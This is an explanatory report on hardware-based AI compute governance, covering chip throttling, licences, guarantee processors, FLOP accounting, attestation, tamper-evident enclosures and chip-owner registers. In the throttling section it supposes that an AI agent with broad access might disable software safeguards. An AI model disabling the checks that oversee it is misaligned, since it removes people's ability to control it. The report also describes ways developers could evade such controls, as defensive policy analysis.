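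The H100 already has fast links within a pod, but no AI chip has a compulsory limit on links outside it. Ansari rates the version of this limit built into chips as speculative and the version that relies on cables and buildings as near-term. Nobody has yet published a calculation of what link speed would prevent frontier training without disrupting other large scientific computations.

#### Training with less communication

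Better training methods may make any such limit ineffective. With low-communication methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and the groups combine their results only after many steps, instead of after every step. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 result from Google DeepMind in which this kind of training produced a comparable model with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

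Suppose two pods each train a copy of Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights fill 810 gigabytes, and the link between them carries 1 gigabyte a second. Sending the weights takes 13.5 minutes. If the pods had to wait for this after every ten-second training step, their chips would be idle 99% of the time. If they combined results only once every hundred steps, they would have nearly 17 minutes between exchanges and could send the weights while training continued.

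The wording of the rule would also matter. If it allowed each chip to send 1 gigabyte a second, a pod of 100 chips could divide the model's weights among them and send them all in about eight seconds.

Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore see only modest near-term benefits in fixed sets, and would use them only alongside mechanisms that track total compute use. They also warn that a developer could split a large run into smaller tasks that each stay within the limit. If the developer used pods belonging to several companies, a regulator would need to know who was behind each one to recognise the tasks as a single run.

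### Slowing a chip by degrees

Stopping a chip completely also stops any harmless work on it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing AI work by a chosen amount instead. Unlike most people working on chip-based rules, they worry about AI systems as well as the people who hold the chips. An AI agent with wide access to a computer might disable safeguards in software, but it could not alter safeguards built into the chip's circuits.

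Their controls restrict the small, fast memories that feed data to the processor. They tested these controls on the two stages of answering a question with a language model, in which the model first reads the whole prompt at once and then writes its answer piece by piece. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level or increased the delay eightfold. The cache is a fast memory that the whole chip shares.

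| Control | Slowdown in reading the prompt | Slowdown in writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less space in the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay before the cache responds | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

A regulator who wanted to slow both stages would therefore need to combine at least two controls. The controls had much less effect on six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, except that switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Each control needs at most about 10,700 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

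These results come from a simulation of an A100, and nobody has built a chip with the controls. The slowest of the three controls tested on prompt reading took 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect. The paper gives this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated clock speed it is 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani tested the controls only on running finished models, so the effect on training is unknown.

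Even if training slowed as much, a determined developer could make up for it with more chips. A chip slowed by 80% does a fifth of its normal work, so the trillion-weight run from the earlier examples, which needs about 10,000 H100s for a year at 40% of full speed, would need 50,000. At RAND's 1%, it would need a million. An 80% slowdown might allow time to investigate a suspicious AI agent, but it would be a weak penalty for a smuggler with a large stock of chips.

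Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the circuits, and they leave open who decides when to slow a chip. They suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed command, which raises the same questions about who has control as a licence does.

### Whether licensing makes a list of owners unnecessary

Inspections and pings work only on chips the regulator knows about. Licensing appears to avoid this problem, because the holder has to come forward for a licence. A smuggler could hide 4,000 locked H100s from every inspector but couldn't train anything on them once the chips' allowances ran out. With Petrie's embedded switches, a chip stolen on its way from the factory would never work.

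This depends on a check that nobody can bypass. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for placing a processor beside the chip to enforce rules, requires that any technically viable way of bypassing the check permanently disable the machine. No existing AI chip meets that standard.

Even with a perfect lock, the regulator must decide which licence requests to grant. It can tell from a chip's ID which chip needs a licence, but not who has the chip. If it approved every request with a genuine ID, a smuggler could apply and get a licence. Petrie says smugglers would have to submit false applications, and suggests that the form could ask for the chip's owner, location and purpose. To spot a false answer, the regulator needs a record to compare it with. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) therefore concludes that on-chip mechanisms would need to be combined with a way to track who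 owns the chips and some form of inspection.

A front company, which buys chips on behalf of a hidden customer, could defeat the scheme without breaking the lock. Suppose a firm in Malaysia lawfully buys 4,000 chips and secretly sends them to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The firm keeps applying for licences in its own name and emails them to the laboratory. Every signature and chip ID is correct. Random numbers do not prevent this, because the laboratory can email them to Malaysia. Only a location check or an inspection would reveal that the chips had gone. Petrie proposes that the regulator stop issuing licences for any chips that an inspector finds missing.

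A licence on a chip also does not identify the customers who rent it. American export licences, which are legal permissions rather than files on a chip, already address this for some advanced chips sold to China. Exporters must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). CNAS suggests linking a licence in the chip's firmware to the terms of the export licence. Commerce could then let the chip's licence lapse if a buyer stopped reporting its users, but it would still have to check whether the reports were true.

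#### Chips without a lock

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Petrie's firmware could in principle run on many of them, and governments or chipmakers could press owners to install it, for example by making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. But neither condition would matter much to a smuggler. The lock would also have no effect on chips made in countries that did not join the scheme. CNAS argues that only a few allied countries would need to cooperate, because together they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That advantage would shrink if other countries learned to make comparable chips.

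How quickly would locked chips replace the rest? Suppose every AI chip sold from the start of 2027 had a lock, and the world's stock continued to grow 2.6-fold a year from the 52 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026. If none of the old chips wore out, the share without a lock would fall quickly:

| End of year | Total stock, in H100-equivalents | Share without a lock |
|---|---|---|
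| 2026 | 52 million | 100% |
| 2027 | 135 million | 38% |
| 2028 | 352 million | 15% |
| 2029 | 914 million | 6% |

But the unlocked chips would still amount to 52 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had worn out, and a hidden run might need only 10,000. Their falling share would matter more for frontier runs, which need more chips every year. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that delay is harmful and that mechanisms which work on existing chips are especially valuable.

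But licensing would make a directory easier to compile. Every locked chip in use would have an applicant the regulator could question, and owners would have a strong reason to register. The regulator would still have to check that applicants were telling the truth and search for unlocked chips by other means.

### Who would control the switch

Whoever issues the licences can stop the chips by letting the licences expire. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and expects many states to reject a system that gives someone else such power over their computers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and control could hinder legitimate business or restrict personal freedom.

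#### Nvidia and China

Nvidia came under pressure over such controls from both the United States and China in the summer of 2025. An American lawmaker had proposed compulsory location checks and restrictions on starting up AI chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports.

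Nvidia replied the following week in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., as a former US government cybersecurity official. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's chips had none of these and never should. He argued that a kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack, create a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control and damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

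CNAS had anticipated part of this argument, writing that governing chips does not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that a licence could be an open condition of use, as it is for much commercial software. Offline licensing also involves no remote command for a hacker to send, because the chip simply needs its licence renewed periodically.

These replies answer the charge of secrecy better than the objection about control. Reber accepts optional software that the owner can manage, but the owner of a locked chip could not refuse the licence and keep using the chip. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing features that might deter customers, but its security warning could still be right, because thousands of hospitals, laboratories and companies might depend on the same signing key.

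#### Lost and stolen keys

A thief who copied the regulator's key could produce unlimited licences that the chips would accept as genuine. Destroying every copy of the key could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of losing the key but makes it easier to steal.

Recovery would be difficult. With Petrie's firmware, the maker could send out an update containing a new public key, but the people using forged licences would not install it. With embedded switches, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. The maker's firmware-signing key needs protection too, because anyone who had it could sign firmware with the licence check removed.

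#### Licences that several governments sign

To guard against both theft and abuse, Petrie proposes requiring several signatures on each licence, from all of the approved regulators or a fraction of them, such as two thirds. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) applies the same principle to the rules, which the parties would set and update together using cryptography. Anyone could inspect the design, so no government would have to trust another's word about what the chips did.

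The number of signatures decides who has power over whom. With five governments, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence | Governments that must refuse in order to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but lets a smaller group of governments shut chips down by refusing to sign. With five signatories, requiring three signatures is the only choice that makes forging and blocking equally hard.

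Nobody has built such a system for AI chips. Ansari notes that supporters of shared approval have not settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage the keys or what to do when one government fails to answer. If each security block needs two licences a day, as Petrie assumes, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 230,000 signatures a second from every participating government. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the keys would have to be in constant use on fast computers, where they are harder to protect than in a vault.

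Shared control might reassure China that the United States could not switch off Chinese chips on its own. But if every licence needed both countries' signatures, China could also shut down American data centres by refusing to sign. A majority rule would remove that veto, but the United States and its allies could then outvote China.

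## Supervisor processors and the security they need

A licence either lets a chip run or stops it, regardless of what the chip is computing. A second processor beside the chip could monitor its computations, then report on them or block only those that a rule forbids. A government that wanted evidence without the power to shut down anyone's data centre could ask for the reports alone.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea in detail and calls it flexHEG. The paper is the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. It starts from the premise that rival governments would need an inspector who could see everything and reveal almost nothing, and that they are unlikely to both trust any institution to do this. The guarantee processor would do the inspector's job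 instead.

### Inside the enclosure

The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor would share one sealed enclosure. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out. It could read them, encrypt whatever leaves, and sign statements about what the chip has done.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a processor in this position an interlock. The closer it sits to the chip, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest starting with the network card, which already sits on the path between servers and often has encryption circuits. Data centres can also replace it without redesigning the AI chip. A network card handles only the data that leaves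 the server, so this version suits an enclosure that holds several chips.

The guarantee processor also has to check that the chip is doing the work its owner declares. In the version that Petrie and Aarne most want to develop, the owner's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the result. The processor would need roughly the computing power of one of the 192 identical units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the whole. The records would be harder to manage. Each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of them a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, and the guarantee processors would have to share the checking and summarising.

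The rules are software, so the parties could change them. As with licences, an update might need signatures from several governments, and replacing the whole system might need more signatures than adjusting one number. If the processor only produces evidence, updates can be voluntary, because each report identifies the version of the rules it used. But if the processor enforces the rules, an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. To prevent this, the chip would need a licence that expires, perhaps every three months, and works only with a recent version of the rules.

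Owners might fear that a later update would add a kill switch or a requirement to report to the authorities. One protection would be to guarantee them some permanent rights, such as the right to use small clusters however the rules change. But a mistake in a permanent rule could never be fixed. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could reliably exclude harmful updates, and think owners would be safer with devices that only verify and never force an update.

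### Counting FLOP without counting twice

Suppose a developer wants to prove that training a model took less than X FLOP. Each chip's output depends on the work of many others. If every result carried a running total of the FLOP used to produce it, the same work would be counted again whenever a result came back to a chip that had contributed to it.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. When a result arrives, the guarantee processor compares the sender's log with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip. The table follows two chips, A and B:

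| Event | Single running total | Log with an entry for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | 2,000 | A 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more | 3,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends the new result back to A | 5,000 (wrong) | A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips routinely send one another.

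The guarantee processor could count its chip's operations by scanning the programs the chip runs, estimating from power use, or reading the performance counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers those counters the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone with firmware access can reach them.

Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A developer could train a model up to the limit, export the weights, and load them, disguised as training data, into a "new" run. The log would then start again from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could examine the incoming data and sign its hash, or the system could accept only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten consecutive runs and would spend more than two years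 waiting between them.

The count can also be too low. If a model writes a thousand practice solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the log may omit the computation used to generate the other 990, because those solutions were never sent to another chip. This omission could become large as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

### One claim, from chip to Verifier

Take a month's training run on 10,000 H100s at 40% of full speed, under a rule that sets X at 10^26 FLOP.

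1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
2. As training proceeds, each processor counts its own chip's work and attaches its log to every result it sends. By the end of the month, the log has 10,000 entries of about 10^21 FLOP each.
3. When the developer exports the finished weights, a guarantee processor adds up the entries and gets about 10^25. It signs a certificate that the weights took less than 10^26.
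4. The developer sends the certificate to the Verifier, who checks the signature against a list of public keys belonging to genuine guarantee processors.

The Verifier learns nothing about the exact total, the number of chips, the data or the model's design. By contrast, Shavit's system needs a training transcript and a trusted cluster to check it.

The certificate can be trusted only if every processor that contributed to it is secure. If a developer broke into one of them, that processor could receive the nearly finished weights, discard their history and pass them on as the product of a small run, and the final signature would still be genuine. To catch this, the Verifier would have to check the other 9,999 chips, whose logs would still record 10^25 FLOP of work that led to no declared model.

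### Checking the cluster

O'Gara and colleagues propose similar reports on a wider range of facts, including the data and training techniques behind a model, where its developer has deployed it, and how many hours a chip has run. Auditors could also test a model without receiving its weights. The researchers also propose checking which chips have fast connections to one another. If a developer declares a small training run but has connected 20,000 chips, that mismatch is a reason to question the declaration.

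Petrie and Aarne show how a cluster check could work. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up its declared partners' public keys and sends each partner an encrypted copy of the key to its own traffic. A chip outside the plan cannot read that traffic, so it cannot secretly join the job. The processors could also send the plan to an outside authority for approval before the job starts.

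An operator whose chips form only small groups with slow outside connections might then be spared more detailed checks. A company that had bought 5,000 chips could prove that all 5,000 were connected in one data centre, and therefore that it had not resold any. This could partly replace a location check, but the Verifier would still have to know how many chips the company had bought.

### What Nvidia's chips can already attest

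Confidential computing is the closest thing to this on the market. It protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. The server's main processor and the AI chip encrypt what they send each other, and the customer can check attestation reports from both chips before sending any data.

The same reports can support claims about training. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building systems that sign a record of the code and data behind a model. An auditor with the full record could confirm that a particular program ran on particular data, but the developer can run a different program without the record-keeping software. Some add-on guarantee processors would need to read a chip's memory directly to supervise it, but as of 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode, a privacy feature, stopped other devices from doing so.

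Until recently, confidential computing was also of little use for large training runs. It initially covered only one H100 at a time. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a later mode that let a customer use several H100s together but left the fast links between them unencrypted.

Blackwell chips encrypt those links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of eight of these chips in one server with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection made running finished models 1% to 3% slower. Training was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1% or 2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% only with top-level support. Asad and Grunseid work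 for a confidential-computing company, and they measured the slowdown without testing whether the protection is secure.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found a gap in what the newer chips can attest. They linked two B300s, a later Blackwell model, in a protected group that exchanged 510 gigabytes a second. A customer could confirm each chip's identity and settings, but could not verify the software that sets up the group or the routing tables that control where traffic between the chips can go. A Verifier could therefore receive an accurate report from every chip and still not know what else was connected to them.

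Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them and is the first product to do so for a whole rack. Nvidia says it is in full production. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a conference held in June, lists a talk on Nvidia's method for protecting work across several machines and the difficulty of attesting dozens of components as one system.

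The protected unit has grown from one chip to a rack of 72 in about two years. The run in the example above would fill about 139 such racks. Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to protect.

### The gap in negative claims

A certificate for one model is no evidence about any other. To show that it has trained *nothing* above the limit, a developer has to account for everything its chips did, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a company has 10,000 sealed H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 300,000 chip-days, and the guarantee processors might report:

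- 180,000 chip-days spent running finished models for customers.
- 60,000 chip-days of small, unconnected training runs, none of which used more than 3,000.
- 57,000 chip-days idle or switched off.
- 3,000 chip-days with no record, because some of the processors failed.

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 116,000 chip-days at full speed. Even if the company had spent all the unrecorded time on one secret run, that run would have been less than 3% of this size. The Verifier can therefore be sure that these chips did not carry out a forbidden run that month, even though some records are missing.

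But a treaty would need proof that *no* chips had been used for a prohibited training run. A company with 10,000 sealed chips could use another 800 H100s in an undeclared building to train a model at the EU's threshold in a year, and every certificate from the sealed chips would still be true. A better guarantee processor would not help, because the undeclared chips would not have one.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore want governments to register unsealed AI chips as well as sealed ones. They would also register data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories, with random inspections at every stage. They expect a census to find the great majority of AI chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of them. However, they accept that it would be hard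 to prove that no government had a secret data centre, and they rely on intelligence agencies to look for one.

Sealed chips can also miss some kinds of evasion and misuse. A developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues think such a system would perform worse, so regulators could compensate with a somewhat lower limit, and could ask for an explanation when a developer starts many similar runs at once. They offer no comparable solution for detecting a user's intent. A chip searching a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

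### When the holder has the chip in hand

All of these certificates depend on a secret key inside a device that the suspect may own for years.

Physical attacks have already broken commercial attestation. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, one of several such attacks on server processors to appear that autumn. With access to the machine, they extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors and could sign false reports. They also showed that this undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the server's main processor. A remote Verifier could therefore receive a valid signature for work that had no protection.

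This rules out relying on today's remote reports alone when the owner is the suspect. The protection may still work for its intended customers, who mostly rent machines in guarded data centres. Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that they do, whereas Yin and Wang describe the memory as closed to outside access but unencrypted.

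#### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive

An enclosure that nobody could ever open without permission would be tamper-proof. No one knows how to build one that would certainly keep out a government, so designers work with two lesser standards:

| Enclosure | What happens when someone breaks in | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | The break-in leaves marks that an inspector can find | Claims about past use, as long as inspectors visit |
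| Tamper-responsive | Sensors detect the break-in, and the device erases its keys and may destroy the chip | Rules that have to hold even if the owner openly defies them |

In a tamper-responsive enclosure, the sensors would run on a battery when the power was off. Erasing the keys would stop the chip from signing more certificates, and their absence would give the Verifier a reason to investigate. The device could also blow many microscopic fuses inside the chip to stop the owner from using it without supervision. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

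Sealed enclosures are hard to use in data centres. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Parts also fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. If technicians had to open enclosures every day, tampering would be easy to hide. One solution is to seal spare chips inside each enclosure and leave the broken ones in place.

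The best comparable products are small security modules that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard. They know of no public break of any of the four, although researchers defeated an older IBM model. They still think a nation state could probably get into the best enclosures available. They cannot estimate the cost of breaking into each device, which a government that wanted to train a large model in secret would have to pay for thousands of devices.

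For this reason, Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections. A developer that wants to fake compliance has to alter many chips without leaving a mark on any that inspectors might pick, and everyone involved has to keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on the software that cheated emissions tests, to show how large such a conspiracy can grow before it is discovered. Relying on the difficulty of secretly altering many chips works well for large training runs but not for theft, because a spy who wants to copy a finished model may need to open only one enclosure.

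#### Why the inspectors came back

David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the four people behind the first part of the ARIA study, originally imagined a system without inspectors. The devices would enforce agreed rules themselves, send nothing to any authority, and be impossible to tamper with. No government would need to know who owned a chip or where it was.

The study drops this version, at least for the first generations. Petrie and colleagues concluded that trusting an enclosure that much would be unjustified until it had been in use for years, so inspectors would have to examine some of the devices. To choose and find them, inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. According to Aarne and Petrie, doing without a register would require perfect enclosures, rules that the devices could always enforce, and no worry about unsealed chips. They think it very unlikely that all three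 conditions would hold when governments first came to depend on the system.

### Whether to trust the maker

The company that makes the guarantee processor could also cheat, or its government could make it cheat. A hidden flaw might let one country's chips pass every check, or let that country spy on other countries' chips.

Publishing a guarantee processor's design lets anyone check it for weaknesses. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust that other companies can build into their own chips. Ansari names both as starting points, as do Petrie and colleagues. A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its maker could publish its design without revealing how the AI chip works. But reviewers can miss a carefully planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American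 encryption standards. They expect planted flaws to be even harder to find in physical defences because the science is less mature. They propose that experts from each side question every design choice until someone can justify it.

An open design also doesn't guarantee that the factory builds devices to match it. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in 1,000, testing it rigorously and comparing its circuits with the published design. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). For the trillion-weight run from the earlier examples, a cheat would need about 4,030 altered devices, and the chance would rise to 98%. Detection also depends on the examiners recognising an altered device when they test one.

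Two rival blocs could also build the system so that neither had to trust the other. Each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each could also build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it would have good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie warn against having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because it could hide a way to restrict its rival's chips. They suggest that doubling the protection might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the system's cost.

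### How long it would take

Ansari adopts an estimate from CNAS's January 2024 report that the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If the leading chip companies had started work that month, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure by a different method. They estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chipmakers begin serious work. Older chips would still be useful for smaller runs after that.

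Adding the parts to existing machines could be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could install them. Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could have such a system in use within two to four years if it proved easy to fit. Their estimates for the separate parts total about 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them. The guarantee processor and a reliable way to record what the chips compute would take the most work. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would need the least new research.

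They hoped for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build this decade. One early prototype, which measures a chip's power use, existed when they wrote in April 2025. A year later, Ansari cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms such as FLOP counters.

Confidential computing has advanced much faster, because companies will pay to keep their models and data secret. Petrie and colleagues want governments to use that demand by requiring attestation and tamper protection in the chips they buy for sensitive work, and in data centres abroad that receive export-controlled models. One obstacle is that nobody has yet written a standard for tamper protection on AI chips that governments could cite in such a requirement.

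## Building a directory of who owns which chip

Inspections, location checks and operating licences all need a list of which chips exist and who is responsible for each one. Shavit proposes a chip-owner directory that links each chip's unique number to its current owner. No single Verifier could compile it, because the factories, packaging plants and buyers are in many countries. Shavit would instead have a consortium of governments compile it on behalf of every Verifier, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its members.

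### From the wafer to the first buyer

A chip factory prints many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, which efficient AI training requires. Inspectors could therefore count the relevant wafers by keeping cameras on the key machines at these factories. A government that tried to build a factory in secret would need lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto the wafer, and other governments could watch who buys them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track the stencils that hold the patterns, some specialised gases, and the equipment for assembling finished chips.

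The number of wafers does not show how many working chips a factory has made, because some chips fail testing. Suppose a factory ships 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large AI chips, and 150,000 of the 600,000 possible chips fail. The directory should then gain 450,000 entries. But if the testing plant also recorded 6,000 good chips as failures, the failure rate would rise only from 25% to 26%, and nobody would notice from the totals. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the rejects or watch the plant destroy them.

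Companies cut and package chips at more sites than they use to make wafers, so this stage is harder to monitor. Shavit wants a chain of custody, with secure transport at every step. If wafers or chips went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. The chain would end when a chip reached its final owner and the consortium entered it in the directory.

Each chip in the directory needs a number that nobody can change. Most makers already issue serial numbers, according to *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate the governance of compute. A number on a label is easy to replace, so Shavit wants the number permanently burned into the chip. Otherwise a dealer could give a stolen chip the number of a broken one.

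The consortium would also have to decide which chips to list. *OHGOOD* favours a broad definition, because officials can easily drop a type of chip from the register later but would struggle to trace unlisted chips once buyers had spread them around the world. Manufacturers could also design chips to fall outside a narrow definition, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 in response to American export controls.

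### Balancing one owner's stock

After the first sale, owners have to report every chip that is resold, lost or destroyed. Shavit thinks data-centre companies, which buy most AI chips, are well equipped to do this. He would exempt the chips that individuals buy, as long as these remain a small share of the total.

The reports let the consortium work out how many chips each owner should have. Here is a year for an invented company:

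| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Plus purchases | 30,000 |
| Minus sales | 12,000 |
| Minus scrapped chips | 3,000 |
| Expected stock | 115,000 |
| Chips found in a full count | 114,200 |
| Missing | 800 |

The company is short by 800 H100s, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold in a year, although many businesses would write off a 0.7% shortfall.

Most of these entries can be checked against another party's reports. The sellers should have reported selling the company 30,000 chips, and the buyers should have reported buying 12,000 from it. If the buyers registered 12,800, the company probably sold 800 chips without reporting them, which would explain the gap. If they registered only 11,200, another 800 chips disappeared on the way to them, and the company must also account for those because it is the last recorded holder.

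Scrapping has no such cross-check. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) roughly estimates that 5% of Nvidia's A100s fail each year in heavy use. At that rate the company would expect about 5,000 failures, so a report of 3,000 scrapped chips would look normal even if 800 of them still worked. The consortium could close this gap by requiring owners to hand in each dead chip before it removes the chip's number.

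The total can also be right when individual entries are wrong. If the company secretly sold 800 new chips and replaced them with 800 old ones from an unlisted source, its racks would still hold the expected number. The consortium therefore has to compare serial numbers as well as totals.

Random inspections test whether listed chips are where the directory places them. Shavit suggests also having inspectors visit data centres found by other means, such as power use, to look for chips missing from the directory. If they find one, its serial number should lead back to the factory and to whoever last reported having it, though that may be a company that no longer exists. Under CNAS's proposal, investigators could go back through all of a chip's previous owners, which would give each seller a reason to check the next buyer.

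### What nuclear accounting can and cannot teach

Nuclear plants do almost the same calculation. At the end of each period, a plant adds the uranium or plutonium it received to its opening stock, subtracts what it shipped out, and compares the result with the amount it measures on site. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, much of which is powder or liquid. Some of it sticks inside pipes, and no instrument measures it perfectly. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be out by 80 kilograms even if nobody had stolen any. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. With chips, any difference between the records and the count means somebody has made a mistake, lost a chip or lied.

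Old gaps in the records also matter less for chips than for plutonium, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. Petrie and Aarne expect older chips to become useless for frontier training within about four years, so a directory that missed many chips at the start could gradually become reliable if it recorded every new one.

But nuclear inspectors have more ways to catch a false declaration. Ansari lists environmental sampling among the IAEA's methods, along with accounting, inspections, remote cameras and satellite images. In 1992, samples from North Korea did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced. Chips leave no comparable residue, and although a satellite may detect the heat from a hidden data centre, inspectors could not tell from the heat whose chips are inside or where they came from.

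The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a limited legal precedent, because it requires full accounting only from countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA. A chip agreement would need full accounting from both countries, which the treaty has never required of them.

### Proposals for a register

CNAS's 2023 paper has the most detailed plan. It addresses the problem that BIS, the American export-control agency, has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be. Exporters would need a licence, which BIS would normally grant on condition that they reported the chips to it. Owners would then report any chips that were resold, lost or destroyed.

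Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and tell their owners to post them to the nearest of 30 American commercial offices abroad. The deadline would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China or Russia. Staff would check the serial number, look for tampering, and use the postal receipt to confirm where the parcel came from. They would return the chip within a day or two. An owner whose chips were in someone else's data centre would have to arrange the shipment with the operator.

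CNAS estimates that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme about $11 million a year. Most of the money would pay 33 staff, and each inspection would add only about $200. Inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year would give BIS 90% confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more in any six-month period. The world is projected to have about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Covering that many chips at the same rate and prices would take 26,000 inspections a year and cost about $16 million, compared with BIS's entire 2025 budget of $191 million. CNAS's estimate allows less than ten minutes of staff time per chip and does not include reading training logs, so inspections under a training treaty would cost more.

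CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes a simpler system in which companies would notify BIS when they export controlled chips or transfer ownership of them. CNAS thinks BIS could require this under its existing powers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) adds that the requirement would cover changes of location or ownership that involve a foreign place or company and more than 100 items, and that exporters would have a month to report them.

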